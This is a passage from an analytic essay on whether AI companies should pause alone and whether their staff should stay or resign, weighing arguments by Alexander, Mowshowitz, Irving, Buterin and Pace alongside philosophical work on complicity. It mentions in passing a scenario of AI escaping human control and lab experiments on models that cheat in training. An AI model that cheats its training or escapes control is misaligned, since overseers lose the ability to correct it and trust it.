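The biggest difference between AI and these biological cases is money. Berg himself thought the Asilomar model would fail on issues "beset with economic self-interest", and his moratorium came before there was a genetic engineering industry to resist it. AI already has an industry that could resist a pause. In 2015, when Altman proposed his AI project to Musk, AI was closer to the position of mirror life. There was far less money in the field then, but no group of leading AI researchers had asked the others not to build it.

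## Staying, leaving or stopping alone

By the autumn of 2026, many people were asking AI companies to stop and their engineers to quit. Someone already inside a company faces a different choice from the one Altman and Musk faced in 2015, because stopping now won't undo however much the company has already sped up the race. The decision depends on how the race would continue without the company, or how the company would continue without the engineer.

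### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander started the debate with "Against SURA", which described careful companies building up a joint lead and then pausing. He would much prefer a general pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause wants an enforceable agreement with China and agrees that stopping alone would not work.

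Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, under which companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their employer is morally better than its competitors. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to carry on.

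Alexander divides the alternatives into Plan A, which is to work for a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. He wants people to try Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, which leaves much of the hope of survival with Plan C. Plan C needs careful companies at the frontier that employ people who understand alignment. If those companies stopped and those people quit, the least careful developers would be in front at the most dangerous moment. Alexander also doubts that SURA would make a global pause more likely.

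He puts the overall chance of doom at 25%. In an exchange with Habryka, he said that a really good version of Plan C had at least a 90% chance of working. He reasoned that such a version would be much better than what he expects to happen, so its risk was probably a little less than half of 25%. This estimate depends on his starting figure, and someone who started at 80% could reason the same way and arrive at nearly 40%. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that the companies might carry out a workable plan badly, or might align their AI and still have no good plan for what to do with it.

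The choice between staying and stopping depends less on how likely disaster is than on how much the careful companies change that likelihood. Someone who thinks the risk is the same whoever leads the race loses little by stopping, whether they put that risk at 90% or 5%.

### Resigning as a warning

Mowshowitz agrees that much of the hope lies in Plan C and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees about what it means for any one person. Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee left the frontier, but nobody is choosing for all of them. When one researcher resigns and explains why, the company loses only that researcher, and the explanation may alarm politicians, the public and former colleagues. Mowshowitz thinks public awareness and informed politicians help under both plans, though not equally. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, but admits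 he is unsure.

He also differs in expecting the people who stay to justify themselves. In his view, anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

His argument applies better to some employees than to others. A capabilities engineer and an alignment researcher who leave can both give the same warning, but the engineer takes away work that speeds up the race, while the researcher takes away work that might make the result safer.

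### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking only the crudest way to stop alone. Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, wants one frontier company to announce that it has stopped capability research. The company could stop just its frontier training runs, or its smaller experiments as well. Its capability researchers would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. The company would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

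The company would define the pause itself. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, because the definition can follow the way the company's own teams already divide their work. The company could later adapt it with other companies and governments. In August 2026, OpenAI set its own terms for a two-week pause, which covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, as PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

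Irving also disputes Alexander's view that getting a company to promise to pause if others do must be easier than getting it to pause. Keeping such a promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. Their leaders find it easy to endorse a pause in principle. Shapira, in *Special Report*, replays an interview from January 2026 in which Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused. "I think so," he said, adding that the coordination would be hard. That answer didn't oblige him to do anything, but if a rival had already stopped, he would have had to explain what more he was waiting for.

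The possibility of resuming also gives rivals a reason to pause. If a company stops for good, its rivals can carry on with one fewer competitor. They can't count on that advantage if the company will return to the race unless they pause too.

Some invented numbers show how much this possibility matters. Suppose the risk of disaster is 25% if a careful company keeps racing, 30% if it stops for good and nobody follows, and 10% if its example produces a general pause that would not have happened otherwise. Stopping for good lowers the risk only if it has more than a one-in-four chance of producing the general pause. Suppose instead that the company resumes after a few months if nobody follows, and the lost time raises the risk by 1 point, to 26%. Stopping then lowers the risk if it has more than a one-in-sixteen chance of producing the general pause.

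A problem with Irving's plan is that the company would have to judge whether its rivals had really joined, using the same ambiguous evidence that he says companies handle badly. In its June call for an option to pause, Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continued "could inherit the lead", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Embedded evaluators could confirm that the first company had stopped, but rivals would have to let evaluators in too.

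Timing is also a problem, because a company that gives up two months of its lead by pausing now may not have them later, when its models are more dangerous and time for safety research is more valuable. But a pause that fails early does less harm than one that fails at the end of the race, and it would show which competitors meant what they said.

### Good guys and doomsday devices

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C's reasoning. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it to an openly nationalist argument for accelerating AI and concludes that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". Both arguments are that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first and use the time gained for good purposes. A Chinese laboratory or a reckless start-up could make the same argument just as sincerely.

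Buterin takes his standard from an essay Alexander wrote in the 2010s. Alexander distinguished methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is the second kind, because a lead is just as useful to a developer with bad values. Buterin also thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If everyone who thought themselves careful followed Plan C, there would be more competitors, all hurrying for the same reason.

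*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces Alexander's answer. He has always wanted a bargain first, but he denies that the better side should surrender once bargaining has failed. He considers both American parties dishonest but supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms just because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also stays on Twitter, which he hates, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

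Ben Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government defeats the cartels, should it reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too? In another, a country builds enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction because a rival is secretly doing the same. In the last, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device, on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

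In Alexander's comparisons, a win for the better side is reasonably safe, as a Ukrainian victory would be for Ukrainians. In Pace's, the better side is building the thing everyone fears. Which set fits AI depends on how dangerous a careful company's superintelligence would be. Alexander's comparisons are closer if the risk is 10% with a careful winner and 50% with a careless one, while Pace's are closer if those risks are 45% and 50%.

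The Mexican example also depends on a government strong enough to defeat both groups, which is roughly what supporters of a global pause hope to create. Ukraine has no such authority to appeal to. It also did not choose its war, whereas Anthropic's founders chose to enter the AI race. Even if Alexander's comparisons justify a careful company's staying in the race, they don't show that it was right to join.

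### "Someone else will do it"

Mowshowitz thinks part of Alexander's post amounts to saying that doing something evil is fine if someone else would do it anyway, and he rejects that claim completely. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, criticizes individuals on moral grounds. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she says she called Joe Carlsmith a sellout after he joined Anthropic. She adds, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

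The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the standard case in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

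Suppose that the other man's research would eventually kill 100 people and George's would kill 80. If the other man is certain to take the job when George refuses it, George saves 20 lives by accepting. If the laboratory has only a probability *p* of finding such a replacement, refusing leads to 100*p* expected deaths, so accepting reduces expected deaths only if *p* is above 80%. If George's reluctance made less difference and his research would kill 95 people, he would need to be more than 95% sure of being replaced.

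This reasoning fits an AI engineer better than an AI company. George would fill a job that already exists, but the founders of a new company add jobs without removing any from their competitors. Even for an engineer, a replacement rarely makes up for the whole loss, because companies compete for a small number of good researchers and whoever takes the job has to leave another one.

Philosophers disagree about what George should do even if someone else would certainly take the job in his place. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, think he should take it and would do nothing wrong by doing so. William MacAskill argued in 2014 that people may take lucrative jobs in morally controversial industries to give the money away, partly because someone else would otherwise do the same work. Williams doubted that George should accept, because he thought each of us has a special responsibility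 for what we do ourselves, rather than for what we fail to stop others from doing.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that making no difference is a weak defence. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made his death any more certain, yet both acted wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together cause a disaster, none of them can escape blame by pointing to the other two. To defend taking part, a careful company needs the stronger claim that its presence makes the outcome better.

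In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, however little difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where adding or removing one bomber crew would hardly have changed the firestorm. Alignment researchers don't fit this description well, because they join a company to prevent an AI disaster. But they also help it sell its models, since customers want models that behave well.

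Taking part in a wrong can be the least bad option. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, its perpetrators controlled many of the refugee camps across the border and diverted aid meant for the refugees. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other sections stayed into 1995 to treat the sick. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who discuss the camps in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), argue that contributing to a wrong can be right on balance, but that whoever does it is still accountable for it.

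In 1964, Hannah Arendt wrote about people who had kept their posts in Nazi Germany to prevent something worse, observing that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". AI companies are not comparable to that regime, but anyone who stays in a job to prevent something worse could forget in the same way. Most of Rotblat's colleagues kept working on the atomic bomb after the German threat had gone.

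"Someone else will do it" is therefore not an excuse. Coercion can excuse people because it makes them less responsible for what they do, but a willing replacement doesn't reduce their responsibility. If someone else really would do the work, doing it adds less harm. That can be part of a justification for someone who would do the work less harmfully than the replacement and has no better option. Only a strict consequentialist would extend that justification to someone who would do the work in the same way.

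### What happened when people left

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The writer Jasmine Sun said in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that his post "broke containment". The singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers posted about it, and Coxon was soon in touch with Bernie Sanders. Within about a week of the resignation, Amodei published his first call to slow the industry. Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You*, thinks the Hugging Face attack, Coxon and the events around them together frightened employees, persuaded the companies to speak up and alerted the public and Washington.

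It is impossible to say how much of this Coxon caused. Detailed reports on the attack had come out less than two weeks before he left. Sun also describes how existing public anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled AI. Coxon gave these worries a human story, and he had something to lose. He later pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*, so it is hard to accuse him of seeking a profit. Anthropic carried on, releasing a new flagship model and selling its shares to the public before the end of November.

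Earlier resignations had narrower effects. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Kokotajlo then helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI escaping human control, which Vice President Vance said he had read. Kokotajlo could perhaps have written it without ever working at OpenAI, but his time there probably won it more readers.

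Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's main alignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so his departure moved expertise from one frontier developer to another. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in a similar way and started a competitor. People who leave one company to build the same technology elsewhere may do nothing to slow the race.

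A resignation works as a warning only if the person is free to speak. In a statement quoted in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, Anthropic acknowledged that its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms by default, and that this conflicted with its mission. It said it was removing the terms and promised not to enforce them against anyone raising concerns about safety. It added that nobody had ever risked losing vested equity for criticising it. People at public institutions may also need to leave before they can speak freely. According to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left Britain's AI Security Institute for that reason after a year in its communications team.

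### What people achieved by staying

Safety staff who stayed can cite research that needed access to a developer's training process, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments on models that cheat.

However, the replaceability argument applies to good work as well as harmful work. An engineer who says somebody else would have built the model anyway should also ask whether somebody else would have done the safety research. Alignment researchers are scarcer than engineers, so the best of them may be harder to replace. But a company that needs safe products to keep its customers would hire somebody to do much of that research.

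There is less evidence that staff who stayed changed their employers' decisions. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra depended on people inside the company who ran the tests and reported bad results, but testers' doubts had not stopped the release of the first Astra. 80,000 Hours explains that such warnings often fail because each week a company holds a model back, its rivals can release a better one and win customers, investors and researchers. The public record probably understates what staff have achieved, because employees usually raise objections in private and outsiders rarely learn about the ones that worked.

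Employees have more influence when they act together. More than 1,300 people at frontier companies have signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei adopted its language in September. In 2023, OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, then reversed its decision in five days because employees threatened to leave en masse unless he returned. The company would have been just as unable to resist if they had demanded a safer release.

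An employee who resigns may not be able to return, which is a reason to stay until leaving would reveal something new or stop something in particular. But this reason applies every month, so it can keep a person at a company through one broken promise after another. Employees can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave and showing it to someone outside the company.
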